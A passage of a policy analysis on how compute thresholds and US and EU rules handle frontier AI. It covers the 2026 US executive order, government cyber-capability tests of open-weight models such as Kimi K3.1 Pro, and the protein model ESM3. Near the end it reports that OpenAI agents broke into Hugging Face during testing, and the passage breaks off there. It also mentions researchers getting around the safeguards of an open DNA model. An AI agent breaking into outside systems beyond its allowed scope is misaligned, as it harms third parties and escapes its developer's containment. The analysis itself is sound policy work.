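Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, tells the national security agencies to build a classified benchmark to test the cyber capabilities of AI models. They must then design a framework through which developers can voluntarily ask whether an unreleased model qualifies as a "covered frontier model", according to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. Developers can give the government up to 30 days to assess such a model before its release. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing Prior to Frontier*.

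The order also says that nothing in it authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) quotes this clause, but argues that the benchmark is a sturdier basis for reviewing models than Biden's order provided, because it can measure when a model has become dangerous. That is an advantage over compute, at least for hacking, but a benchmark of cyber capabilities would not identify a model whose main danger was in biology.

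Ten days later, on 12 June, the government went well beyond a voluntary process when the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare article (Conner, 2026). Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. Export controls let the department require a licence before a company sends certain goods, software or technology abroad or shares them with foreign nationals. The order's clause against mandatory licensing did not prevent this, because it limits only what the order itself authorises, and the department already had the power to impose export controls.

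The next model affected was OpenAI's GPT-5.6. On 26 June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reported that only a small set of American companies seemed to be getting the model, at the government's request. It attributed the earlier action against Anthropic's model Fable to security fears and called the whole arrangement a de facto involuntary licensing regime. Because OpenAI was responding to a request, there may have been no formal decision to challenge.

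The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner listed open questions, including which models it covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. In late September, the White House had announced another executive order and an accord with AI companies. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with companies instead of regulating them.

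### What case-by-case action gains and loses

Officials who judge each model separately can in principle act against a model that every threshold misses, because they can consider its capabilities even if it took little compute to train and its developer earns little. They can also act quickly. The Commerce Department moved against Anthropic within days of the June order, while the EU has been discussing a new compute threshold since at least 2025.

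The June cases don't show this advantage in practice, though. Anthropic and OpenAI were both well above $500 million in revenue, and their newest models had almost certainly passed 10^26, so SB 53 would have covered them anyway. But SB 53 couldn't have stopped a release, because it mainly requires disclosure. The federal government used a stronger power on companies that were already under scrutiny. It has yet to show that it would notice a dangerous model from a company nobody was watching, and such a company could decline to take part in a voluntary process.

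Withdrawal also works only while the developer controls the model. Anthropic could switch off access to models on its own servers. A developer loses that control once it publishes a model's parameters, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

The clearest loss is predictability. A developer can estimate its compute and look up its revenue before it starts training, but it can't know how its model will score on a secret test. It might spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then learn that it isn't allowed to sell the model yet. By late June, some people in the industry wanted Biden-style regulation back, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics generally approves of the June order, but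 warns in *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* that the process could favour established companies and give future administrations too much leverage over developers.

Decisions of this kind are also hard to review. Heath (2026) argues in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that the order relies on broad executive discretion and tries to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. Export controls make this worse because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the department's decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally lets the public comment on new federal rules and lets courts overturn arbitrary decisions.

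Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Anyone can read SB 53 and see that it requires little of a small developer with a dangerous model, and the legislature has admitted this. When criteria are unpublished, outsiders can't tell whether a model on the market passed the government's tests or never took them. They also can't easily judge whether the 19 days without Anthropic's models prevented any harm.

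Keeping some of the tests secret makes sense, because developers could otherwise train their models to do well on them and attackers might learn from them. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a compute or capability screen, so that developers know whether the government will review their model. Maldonado wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a definition based on capabilities and update it regularly. Either proposal would make the system more predictable, but a company that disagreed with a decision would still need somewhere to appeal.

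Congress may instead adopt the states' approach. The draft Great American AI Act uses SB 53's definition of a frontier model but would add independent audits and security testing. The federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. If the draft became law with its current definition, its frontier rules would not cover general-purpose models trained with less than 10^26 operations anywhere in the country.

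## Open-weight and small models that approach the frontier in hacking skill

A compute threshold can catch dangerous models only if dangerous abilities take more compute than the threshold. Hacking is a good test of this because government testers have given many models the same tasks. In 2026 the best open-weight models performed about as well as closed models (those that stay on their developers' servers) released four to seven months earlier. All of these open models were probably below the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and at least one may have been below the European threshold of 10^25.

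### The British study of July 2026

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first public comparison of open and closed models' hacking skills. The comparison covers two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. AISI chose them because each was a candidate for the most capable open model at hacking when it came out.

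One part of the study used 70 short tasks that each test a specific skill, such as finding flaws in a program or working with cryptography. The institute grades the tasks by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little security knowledge, 25 need one to three years in the field, 19 need three to ten years, and eight need more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

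The other part tested whether a model could carry out a whole attack by itself. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network of about 20 machines, with a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. GLM-5.2 kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking even when it was new.

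The gap of four to seven months comes from these results. In earlier internal tests, the institute had found a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. The simulated networks have no active defenders, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms, so success there doesn't mean a model could break into a well-run company. On the other hand, the institute made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance and thinks it slightly underestimated them. The study covers only hacking, and its closed comparison models date from February 2026 or earlier. In April, two newer closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and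 GPT-5.5, made some of the largest gains the institute had seen, and AISI couldn't predict from the study whether open models would make similar gains.

The open models were also much cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28. At those rates, an attacker could make about 45 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5, which partly makes up for V4-Pro's lower reliability.

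Safeguards did little to restrict the open models. V4-Pro refused some tasks, but inconsistently. A developer that publishes a model's weights also can no longer monitor for misuse or ban users. The institute therefore sees the gap as the time defenders have to prepare before the same abilities become available without such protections.

### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, launched the next strong open model, Kimi K3, on 16 July and later published its weights (TechInformed, *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*). UK AISI tested it with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 reached step 17 of the same 32-step attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.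 K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven out of ten.

K3 was further behind at turning known software flaws into working attacks. On 41 such tasks it scored 32 percent, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2, but it never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can take over the target. The best closed models reached it on an average of 20 tasks. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that every publicly evaluated model scored zero on a set of long tasks at the end of 2025. Closed models began solving some of them in early 2026 and K3 followed within months, but the closed models were still more reliable over long operations.

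Moonshot announced a successor, K3.1 Pro, in October and published its weights in November. This time it tried to limit the model's hacking ability before release. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the company removed security-related data from the training material while keeping general coding skills. Moonshot said it did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

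K3.1 Pro nevertheless did as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June 2026, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026) gives the scores. K3.1 Pro completed the attack on the first network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. On the second network, where the model started outside it without a password, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 never. Neither model could break into the third, which had no known weakness, though OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models could. K3.1 Pro refused nothing, and a successful run on the second network cost about $42.

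Ten or twelve attempts per network are too few to rule out modest differences between the two models. The tests also didn't cover writing new exploits (working attacks on a particular flaw), a skill that Moonshot had measured and reduced, according to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The precaution may have worked for that skill, but it didn't stop the model from attacking networks, probably because such attacks depend heavily on general coding and planning.

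Mythos 5 was about four and a half months older than K3.1 Pro, so the gap was still within the range the institute had measured in July. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimates that open models trail closed ones by six to seven months, using an Epoch AI index on which another open model, GLM-5.3, came first.

### Which side of the thresholds the open models fall on

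The usual formula gives a rough estimate of each model's training compute. The technical reports *GLM-5* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) give its inputs for three models. The row for Kimi K3 is based on assumptions explained below.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | Below both thresholds |
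| GLM-5 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 | Below both thresholds |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | About 3 percent below 10^25 |
| Kimi K3 | 86 billion (assumed) | 33 trillion (assumed) | 1.7 × 10^25 | Above 10^25, below 10^26 |

GLM-5, released in February 2026, is the predecessor of GLM-5.2, the model in the British study. If Z.ai built GLM-5.2 on the same base, later training would have had to add about 46 percent more compute to reach the European threshold. That is a large increase, but possible now that developers use so much compute for reinforcement learning.

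V4-Pro's estimated compute is too close to 10^25 to tell whether the model passes the threshold. It would pass if its post-training took more than about 3 percent of the pre-training compute, and the share for DeepSeek's R1 was about 20 percent. DeepSeek trained a separate specialist version of V4 for each field, such as mathematics or coding, and then taught a single model to imitate them all. The total is therefore more likely than not to be above 10^25.

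K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Maier, but only those active for each token count toward training compute. The figure of 86 billion assumes that K3 activates the same share of its parameters as V4-Pro, about 3 percent. If K3 was trained on as many tokens as V4-Pro, it would pass 10^25 with more than about 51 billion active parameters, which seems likely for a model of its size. It would need about 500 billion to pass 10^26, which seems unlikely. K3.1 Pro had more reinforcement learning, but its total compute would reach 10^26 only if that training used nearly five times as much compute as all of K3's pre-training.

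If K3's training compute is above 10^25 FLOP, the AI Act's threshold would have covered the open model that was best at hacking in July 2026 before anyone had tested it. That would be evidence in favour of compute as a proxy for risk, at least at that level. It would also be evidence against raising the threshold to 10^26, which the study for the Commission's research centre recommends, because K3 and K3.1 Pro would then lose the presumption of systemic risk.

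The American threshold does much worse, because California's law almost certainly covers Mythos 5 but probably not K3.1 Pro. The two models performed alike on the same networks, and only K3.1 Pro can no longer be withdrawn. Neither result shows that a model could cause the deaths or billion-dollar damage the law addresses. But if Mythos 5's abilities are a good reason for its developer to publish a safety framework, K3.1 Pro's similar abilities are an equally good reason for Moonshot to publish one.

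In *Beyond FLOPs*, the lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn suggest that developers might train a model right up to a threshold and then stop, which could leave it more prone to errors than full training would. V4-Pro's total training compute is 3 percent below the threshold, which is what such a developer would aim for, though in DeepSeek's case it could easily be a coincidence.

### Small models and the flaws that Mythos found

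In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its skill at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. AISLE, a security company with its own AI system for finding and repairing such flaws, then tested whether much smaller models could recognise the ones Anthropic had publicised. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort reports that all eight of the small or cheap models he tried recognised the best-known flaw, which had been in the FreeBSD operating system for 17 years. Each model was given the code once and had no tools.

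The smallest of them, GPT-OSS-20b, uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens. A model of that size would have to be pre-trained on more than 460 trillion tokens, about 14 times as many as V4-Pro was trained on, to reach 10^25 FLOP. If such models could really do what Mythos did, no practical compute threshold would separate dangerous models from harmless ones.

The test doesn't show that open models can find and exploit such a flaw unaided, as Fort himself says. AISLE had already isolated the faulty code and explained how it fitted into the rest of the system, whereas Mythos had searched whole programs, where most of the difficulty is knowing where to look. The models also did much worse on a second, subtler flaw. Only one of the eight worked it out in full, although that model had just 5.1 billion active parameters.

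Another security company, Semgrep, repeated the exercise with less help. Its *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested whether three leading closed models and two that Semgrep classed as open source could find the same two flaws in whole files, with eight attempts each. None gave a fully correct answer. They came closer when they were given only the relevant function, but Semgrep still didn't consider any of them reliable.

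Many of the small models also reported flaws that weren't there. After a reader raised the problem, Fort showed six models a repaired version of the FreeBSD code, three times each. Twelve of the 18 answers still reported a flaw, and three of the models got it wrong every time. Anyone using these models to search a large program would have to check many false alarms. Fort argues that a good system around the model can filter them out.

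That answer also favours Fort's company, AISLE, which sells such a system. So does his main conclusion, that the system matters more than the model. Semgrep has a similar interest, since it sells code-scanning software and recommends using conventional tools to narrow the search before a model looks at the code. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 failed Semgrep's whole-file test along with the open models, so the test shows how far ahead Mythos was of everything else but gives little evidence about whether other large closed models are better at this than open ones.

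The AISLE test does show a limit of compute thresholds. They count the compute used to train a model, but the ability to find flaws may come from a model combined with search tools and expert knowledge. Lowering the threshold enough to include GPT-OSS-20b would be a poor solution because it would cover hundreds of models that are as useful to defenders as to attackers.

### Why computation and capability come apart

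Better designs give developers more capability from the same compute. GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters, about twice as many as its predecessor, GLM-4.5, but the number active at a time rose only from 32 to 40 billion, so the compute per token grew by about a quarter. *GLM-5* also describes a method that limits the model's attention to the most relevant parts of a long text, which cuts the compute used for attention by a factor of 1.5 to 2. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn cite Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that performed about as well as standard models trained on more than six times as many tokens.

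Distillation can save even more compute. Solar Open 2, a Korean model, has 15 billion active parameters and trained on 10 trillion tokens, which works out to about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of V4-Pro's total. Its developers chose those tokens from a pool twice as large, trained twelve specialist models and distilled them into one. According to *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), the resulting model roughly equals V4-Pro on a test of Korean office work, scoring 86.8, up from 3.4 for the previous version. This suggests that a developer can come close to a much larger model at a narrow skill, which could be hacking. But it is a single test in the language the model was built for, so it doesn't show that the two models are equal in general.

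A developer can also distil someone else's model, which New York's amended law no longer covers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation might explain why K3 was so much weaker than the best American models at writing exploits. The British and American testers didn't examine this explanation, but if it is right, distillation passes on broad skills more easily than the most difficult ones.

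Developers can change a model quickly by training it further, without building a new base model. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro from the same base as K3 in about three months, mainly through more reinforcement learning. Once a model's weights are public, other people can also continue its training. Under the American state laws, a group that trained K3 further on hacking tasks would start with a very capable model, but its count of training compute would start at zero.

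The last reason is the computation that a model uses when it runs. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the small V4-Flash, which took about a quarter of V4-Pro's training compute, achieves comparable results on reasoning tasks if it has more tokens to think with, though it is still behind on the hardest tasks that require it to act over many steps. These tokens, which no training threshold counts, are very cheap compared with training. A run of 100 million tokens on V4-Pro takes about

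2 × (49 × 10^9) × 10^8 ≈ 10^19 FLOP

or one millionth of the compute used to train the model. The user decides how much of this to buy, so a regulator who looks only at training can't know how much ability people will get out of the model.

### The argument over compute, two years on

Critics raised most of these points before the 2026 models existed. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from the research arm of Cohere, which develops language models, argued that compute is a poor guide to capability and capability a poor guide to risk. It pointed out that Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, which had more than 20 times as many parameters. On risk, it compared a compute threshold to judging the danger of electricity by its wattage, regardless of whether the current runs through a refrigerator or a bare wire.

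The argument about capability has held up well. GLM-5 matched Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on average in its developers' own tests, with less than a fifth of the compute that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. The comparison with electricity also fits open-weight models, because the same abilities are more dangerous when nobody can monitor their use or switch the model off. But for hacking, at least, the government tests have supplied much of the evidence that was missing when Cohere warned that thresholds would divert safety staff from problems like bias and misinformation to "hypothetical and un-evidenced risks".

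Heim and Koessler defend compute as a first filter partly because developers can measure it early and outsiders can verify it. Early measurement matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones, because developers cannot withdraw public weights if a later test finds a problem.

Outsiders can estimate the training compute of GLM-5 and V4-Pro because their developers published the number of active parameters and training tokens. Verifying the estimates is harder, because someone who has the weights can find out the number of active parameters but not the number of tokens.

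How well a compute threshold works as a filter depends mostly on where regulators set it. The leading open models of 2026 are close to the European threshold. By the estimates above, they used between about 7 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 operations in training, so a threshold of 5 × 10^24 would have included GLM-5, V4-Pro and K3, and one of 10^26 would have included none of them. A lower threshold would also bring in many ordinary models, and the AI Office already has too few staff to examine those above the current one. Lowering it would therefore be workable only if the duties were light, of the kind Heim and Koessler propose, such as a standard set of hacking tests before release.

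Even a well-chosen threshold would soon be out of date. If better algorithms continue to halve the compute needed for a given ability every nine months, a developer could match K3 with less than 10^25 FLOP about seven months after its release. Cohere proposed replacing fixed thresholds with moving ones that cover the models scoring highest on regularly updated tests of capability or risk. For hacking, such a rule would have covered K3.1 Pro however little compute Moonshot had used. But regulators can't apply it until there is a model to test, which can leave very little time before the weights are released. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of K3 on 23 July, four days before the date by which Moonshot planned to release the weights.

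## ESM3: a protein-design model outside the category of general-purpose AI

The AI Act's 10^25 threshold and the power to designate models below it as posing systemic risk apply only to general-purpose models. ESM3, which designs proteins, probably isn't a general-purpose model under the European Commission's guidelines. Its developer therefore seems to have none of the systemic-risk duties, even though biological weapons are among the dangers those duties cover. Training the model with more compute would not change this.

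### What ESM3 does

A protein is a chain of amino acids. Their order, called the sequence, largely determines how the chain folds into a three-dimensional structure, and the structure largely determines the protein's function. According to Biohub's announcement, *ESM3*, the model was the first generative model to work with sequence, structure and function together.

*Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes, Rao and colleagues, 2024) explains how ESM3 was built. The model represents a protein as parallel rows of tokens. One row gives the amino acid at each position, another classifies the shape of the chain around that position as one of 4,096 local shapes, and others describe function. During training, the developers hid a varying share of the tokens, and the model learned to predict them from the rest. A user can therefore supply, for example, part of a structure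 and a keyword, and the model fills in the rest.

The developers tested ESM3 on green fluorescent protein, which makes some jellyfish glow and which biologists use to see inside cells. They made 96 of ESM3's designs in the laboratory and found a faintly glowing one unlike any known protein. They then used the model to improve it and tested 96 more designs. The best was about as bright as natural versions, although its sequence was only 58 percent identical to the closest known fluorescent protein. Hayes and colleagues published the final paper in *Science* in February 2025.

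EvolutionaryScale, a company that grew out of Meta's research on proteins, trained ESM3 in three sizes. Anyone can download an open version of the smallest. Users can reach the other two only through EvolutionaryScale's servers, where the company can filter requests and cut off access.

### Which version used 10^24 operations

The most detailed legal study of the model is by Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*. They would like the AI Act's strictest duties to apply to ESM3, but conclude that the Act doesn't meaningfully regulate it at present. They also write that the smallest version took 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Hayes and colleagues give that figure for the largest version:

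| Version | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1.4 billion | 80 or 320 billion | 6.7 × 10^20 or 2.7 × 10^21 | Open version to download |
| Medium | 7.7 billion | 550 billion | 2.5 × 10^22 | Company's servers |
| Large | 98.5 billion | 1.8 trillion | 1.07 × 10^24 | Company's servers |

The small model has two figures because the developers trained it for two different lengths of time. The usual formula agrees with the paper. For the large version it gives

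C ≈ 6 × (98.5 × 10^9) × (1.8 × 10^12) ≈ 1.06 × 10^24 FLOP

and for the longer run of the small one

C ≈ 6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (320 × 10^9) ≈ 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP

The small version would have needed about 127 trillion tokens to reach 1.07 × 10^24 floating-point operations, roughly 400 times as many tokens as it processed in that run.

The mistake affects the legal argument. Qureshi and colleagues focus on the open version because an attacker could run it most easily, and they say that even this version is ten times above the 10^23 FLOP figure in the Commission's guidelines. If the open version took about as much compute as other models of its size, it is at least 37 times below that figure, and only the large version is above it.

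### Whether ESM3 counts as general-purpose

Under Article 3(63) of the AI Act, a general-purpose model displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other systems. ESM3 clearly meets the last condition, since other software can use its predictions to rank or screen protein designs. Whether it meets the other two is uncertain. ESM3 can generate new sequences, predict structures and functions, and find a sequence that would fold into a given structure. A biologist may consider these distinct tasks, but they all concern proteins, and the Act neither defines significant generality nor specifies whether versatility within one field is enough.

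The Act's recitals support both answers. Under Recital 98, a model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters and learned from a large amount of data by self-supervision, which means predicting parts of the data from other parts. Even the small version of ESM3 has enough parameters. Recital 99's typical examples, however, are models that handle text, audio, images or video.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) favour the narrower reading. Their main criterion is training compute above 10^23 FLOP combined with the ability to generate language, or to turn text into images or video. The Commission chose language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. In its view, "No other modality confers such a wide range of capabilities." Its examples of models outside the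 category include those trained specifically to model weather or physical systems, which Qureshi and colleagues consider a close match for ESM3.

The compute threshold also fits biology poorly. The European Commission says that 10^23 FLOP is typical for a model with a billion parameters trained on a large dataset. By the usual formula, such a model would need to train on about 17 trillion tokens to use that much compute. The small ESM3 has enough parameters for Recital 98, but it trained on at most 320 billion tokens, so its compute falls far below the guidelines' threshold.

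Hopkins (2025) argues in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law* that the large version could already satisfy both parts of the criterion. The guidelines don't specify human language, and ESM3 reads and writes protein sequences, which biologists often describe as a language. But Qureshi and colleagues point out that the guidelines refer to text and speech, and ESM3 takes no instructions in human language. Their reading is more convincing, because the Commission chose language for the unusually wide range of things a model can do with it.

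Hopkins's other argument is stronger. Even if ESM3 fails the main criterion, the guidelines' exception for versatile models could cover it. The guidelines are also not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission could therefore treat ESM3 as general-purpose without a change in the law. Until it says it will, a developer can reasonably conclude that a protein model is outside the Act, because the Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines.

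### Why the power to designate does not help

The Commission can designate models below 10^25 FLOP as having systemic risk, but Article 51 limits this power to "a general-purpose AI model". If ESM3 isn't one, the Commission can't designate it, however dangerous it might be. The designation criteria in Annex XIII wouldn't apply to ESM3 either, even though they list biological sequences as an example of the kinds of input and output to consider.

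If a chatbot and a specialised protein model were equally good at designing a harmful protein, the Commission could designate the chatbot because of that ability, but it could not designate the protein model.

Qureshi et al. and Hopkins infer from the mention of biological sequences that lawmakers were worried about biological risks. That is probably right, and Recital 110 also refers to lower barriers to developing weapons. But lawmakers didn't necessarily mean to cover specialised models, since the wording of Annex XIII also fits a language model that can read DNA or protein sequences as well as text.

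Even if the Commission accepted ESM3 as general-purpose, it would have to show that the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced general-purpose models. ESM3 was at the frontier of protein design when it came out, but it can't write a computer program or answer a question in English. Qureshi and colleagues treat its strength in protein design as a reason to designate it. The Act doesn't say whether leading in one field is enough, and EvolutionaryScale would probably contest that point.

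The Act's exemption for scientific research could be a further obstacle. *Artificial Intelligence for Biology* (Ruiz Serra, Fortuna and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Commission's research centre, says the exemption leaves models used for scientific research and development largely out of the Act's practical reach. Hopkins, however, reads the exemption as covering only models developed solely for research, and therefore thinks the large ESM3 model, which is commercially available, doesn't qualify.

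### Proposed remedies

The quickest remedy that Qureshi and colleagues propose is for the Commission to interpret "generality" broadly, accept ESM3 as a general-purpose model and then designate it. They would pair this with new guidelines that drop the language requirement, make an exception to it, or add a test for versatility within a specialised field. The Commission could do all this without new legislation. Hopkins also wants general guidance, because case-by-case decisions would leave out any model that nobody brought to the AI Office's attention.

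If the Commission dropped only the language requirement, the large ESM3 would meet the main criterion, but the version that anyone can download would still fall short on compute. A test for versatility within a field could include the open version, but it might also bring in many harmless models from university groups. Most of these groups would then have to follow rules on copyright and training-data summaries, which do little to prevent biological attacks. The risk assessments would apply only to models that the Commission later designated.

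Qureshi and colleagues also consider amending Article 51 so that the Commission could designate any model that meets the Annex XIII criteria, whether or not it is general-purpose. This would remove the obstacle completely, but amending the Act would take a long time.

Lastly, Qureshi and colleagues suggest using other EU laws. The EU could add biological models to its list of dual-use items (goods and software with both civil and military uses), which exporters need a licence to send abroad. They acknowledge that export controls would do nothing about misuse inside the EU. The EU could also require risk assessments under the proposed Biotech Act.

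Any duty to assess a biological model also requires a reliable method. Ruiz Serra and colleagues, who surveyed 480 such models, found that the AI Act and the proposed Biotech Act rely on assessment methods that don't exist yet. If the Commission designated ESM3 now, EvolutionaryScale would have to devise many of the tests itself, and the AI Office would have little to compare the results with.

### The American threshold for biological data

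Executive Order 14110, which was briefly in force in the United States, set a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold. Because this lower threshold was based on training data, it applied whether or not a model could use language or do many different things.

The large ESM3 exceeds that threshold by a factor of almost 11. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* found that an earlier protein model, xTrimoPGLM-100B, exceeded it by a factor of six, and that more than a dozen models were within a factor of ten of it. The open ESM3 was well below the threshold, so the order would have covered only the version that the company can control.

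Lowering the threshold further might not have helped much. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* concludes that progress in biological AI depends more on the amount and quality of data than on compute, and that compute may matter even less for abilities related to misuse. The larger versions of ESM3 did solve harder design problems than the small one, so compute still matters, but it seems to be a weaker proxy for danger in biological models than in language models.

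No equivalent for biosecurity had replaced the revoked order by April 2026, according to *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (2026), a hackathon project that examined 14 American policies and rules. Most of the remaining policies apply at later stages, such as when a customer orders synthetic DNA. For example, federal guidance from 2023 recommends that DNA suppliers screen orders for sequences from a government list of dangerous pathogens and toxins.

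The newer AI rules don't cover ESM3. California's and New York's laws also apply only to general-purpose models, and the large ESM3 used about a ninetieth of their compute threshold. The benchmark in the June 2026 executive order measures hacking ability. No American law seems to require the developer of a model like ESM3 to test it for biological risks before release.

### The dispute over how much danger such tools add

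Experts disagree about whether this gap matters much in practice. As summarised by Qureshi and colleagues, Peppin and colleagues (2025) describe current biological tools as highly capable but unlikely to add to real-world risk, and note that there are few robust models for assessing that risk. But Qureshi and colleagues also cite Brent and McKelvey (2025) and a RAND report by Luckey and colleagues (2025) as finding it highly likely that AI will significantly help people develop biological or chemical weapons.

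Part of the disagreement may come from different ideas of the danger. Hopkins distinguishes between helping more people to carry out an attack, which chatbots might do by explaining things to novices, and making the worst attacks worse, which specialised models might do when experts use them. Evidence that novices gain little from ESM3 would be reassuring about the number of attackers, but it would be weak evidence about what an expert could do.

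Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They report that Peppin and colleagues would count a tool's contribution as meaningful only if the tool changed the outcome by itself. They counter this with earlier work by Sandberg and Nelson, which found that making several steps a little easier can raise the overall chance of success.

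Some invented numbers show how this works. If an attacker has an even chance at each of seven independent steps, the chance of completing all seven is 0.5^7, or about 0.8 percent. If a tool raises the chance at four steps to 60 percent, the total becomes

0.6^4 × 0.5^3 ≈ 1.6 percent

so the risk doubles although no single step has become easy. But if one of the other three steps has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the same tool raises the total from about 1.6 to 3.2 in 100,000. The risk has still doubled, but it remains very small. Sceptics can therefore accept the mathematics and still think that the practical obstacles keep the danger low.

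The seven-step analysis can't show which view is more accurate. Qureshi and colleagues based their ratings on ESM3's documentation and their own judgement, without experiments. They also acknowledge that their model combines obtaining materials, getting access to a laboratory and avoiding detection into a single step, although these are major obstacles.

ESM3's developers removed 10.6 million sequences related to viruses and listed dangerous agents from the open version's training data, along with 14 percent of the function keywords. In their tests, the filtered model's predictions of how mutations affect viral proteins had a correlation of 0.17 with laboratory measurements, compared with 0.28 for a similar model without the filtering. For other proteins, the correlation was 0.45 with filtering and 0.46 without. All the outside experts the developers consulted thought that the benefits of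 releasing the model greatly outweighed the risks.

These results favour the sceptics on this model, because even the unfiltered version was not very good at predicting the effects of viral mutations. They are less reassuring about filtering as a general safeguard. Epoch AI warns that further training can restore a missing ability once a model's weights are public. Ruiz Serra and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which researchers got around the safeguards of Evo 2, an open DNA model with similarly filtered training data, and obtained sequences closely resembling dangerous human pathogens. A resemblance on a computer doesn't show that a sequence would work in a living organism or that an attacker could produce it.

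EvolutionaryScale took more precautions than most developers in this field. Epoch AI's survey of 1,196 models found documented safeguards for 95 percent of frontier language models but only 1.4 percent of the other biological models. Many of those others are probably harmless, but only 2.5 percent of all the models surveyed had a documented risk assessment, so for most of them nobody has published the evidence needed to judge. If a developer built a more capable successor to ESM3 without these precautions, neither the AI Act as the Commission now interprets it nor any American law identified here would clearly require them.

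## The Hugging Face intrusion and models used inside their developer

A general-purpose model can also fall outside the AI Act, however much compute its training used, if its developer never releases it. The Act's duties for these models begin when a provider places a model on the EU market. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own using software tools) broke into the model-hosting platform Hugging Face, and an unreleased research model did most of the damage. But a commercial model also took part, so the Act probably covered some of what happened. The main failures were in how OpenAI contained its tests and responded to earlier warnings.

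### What happened

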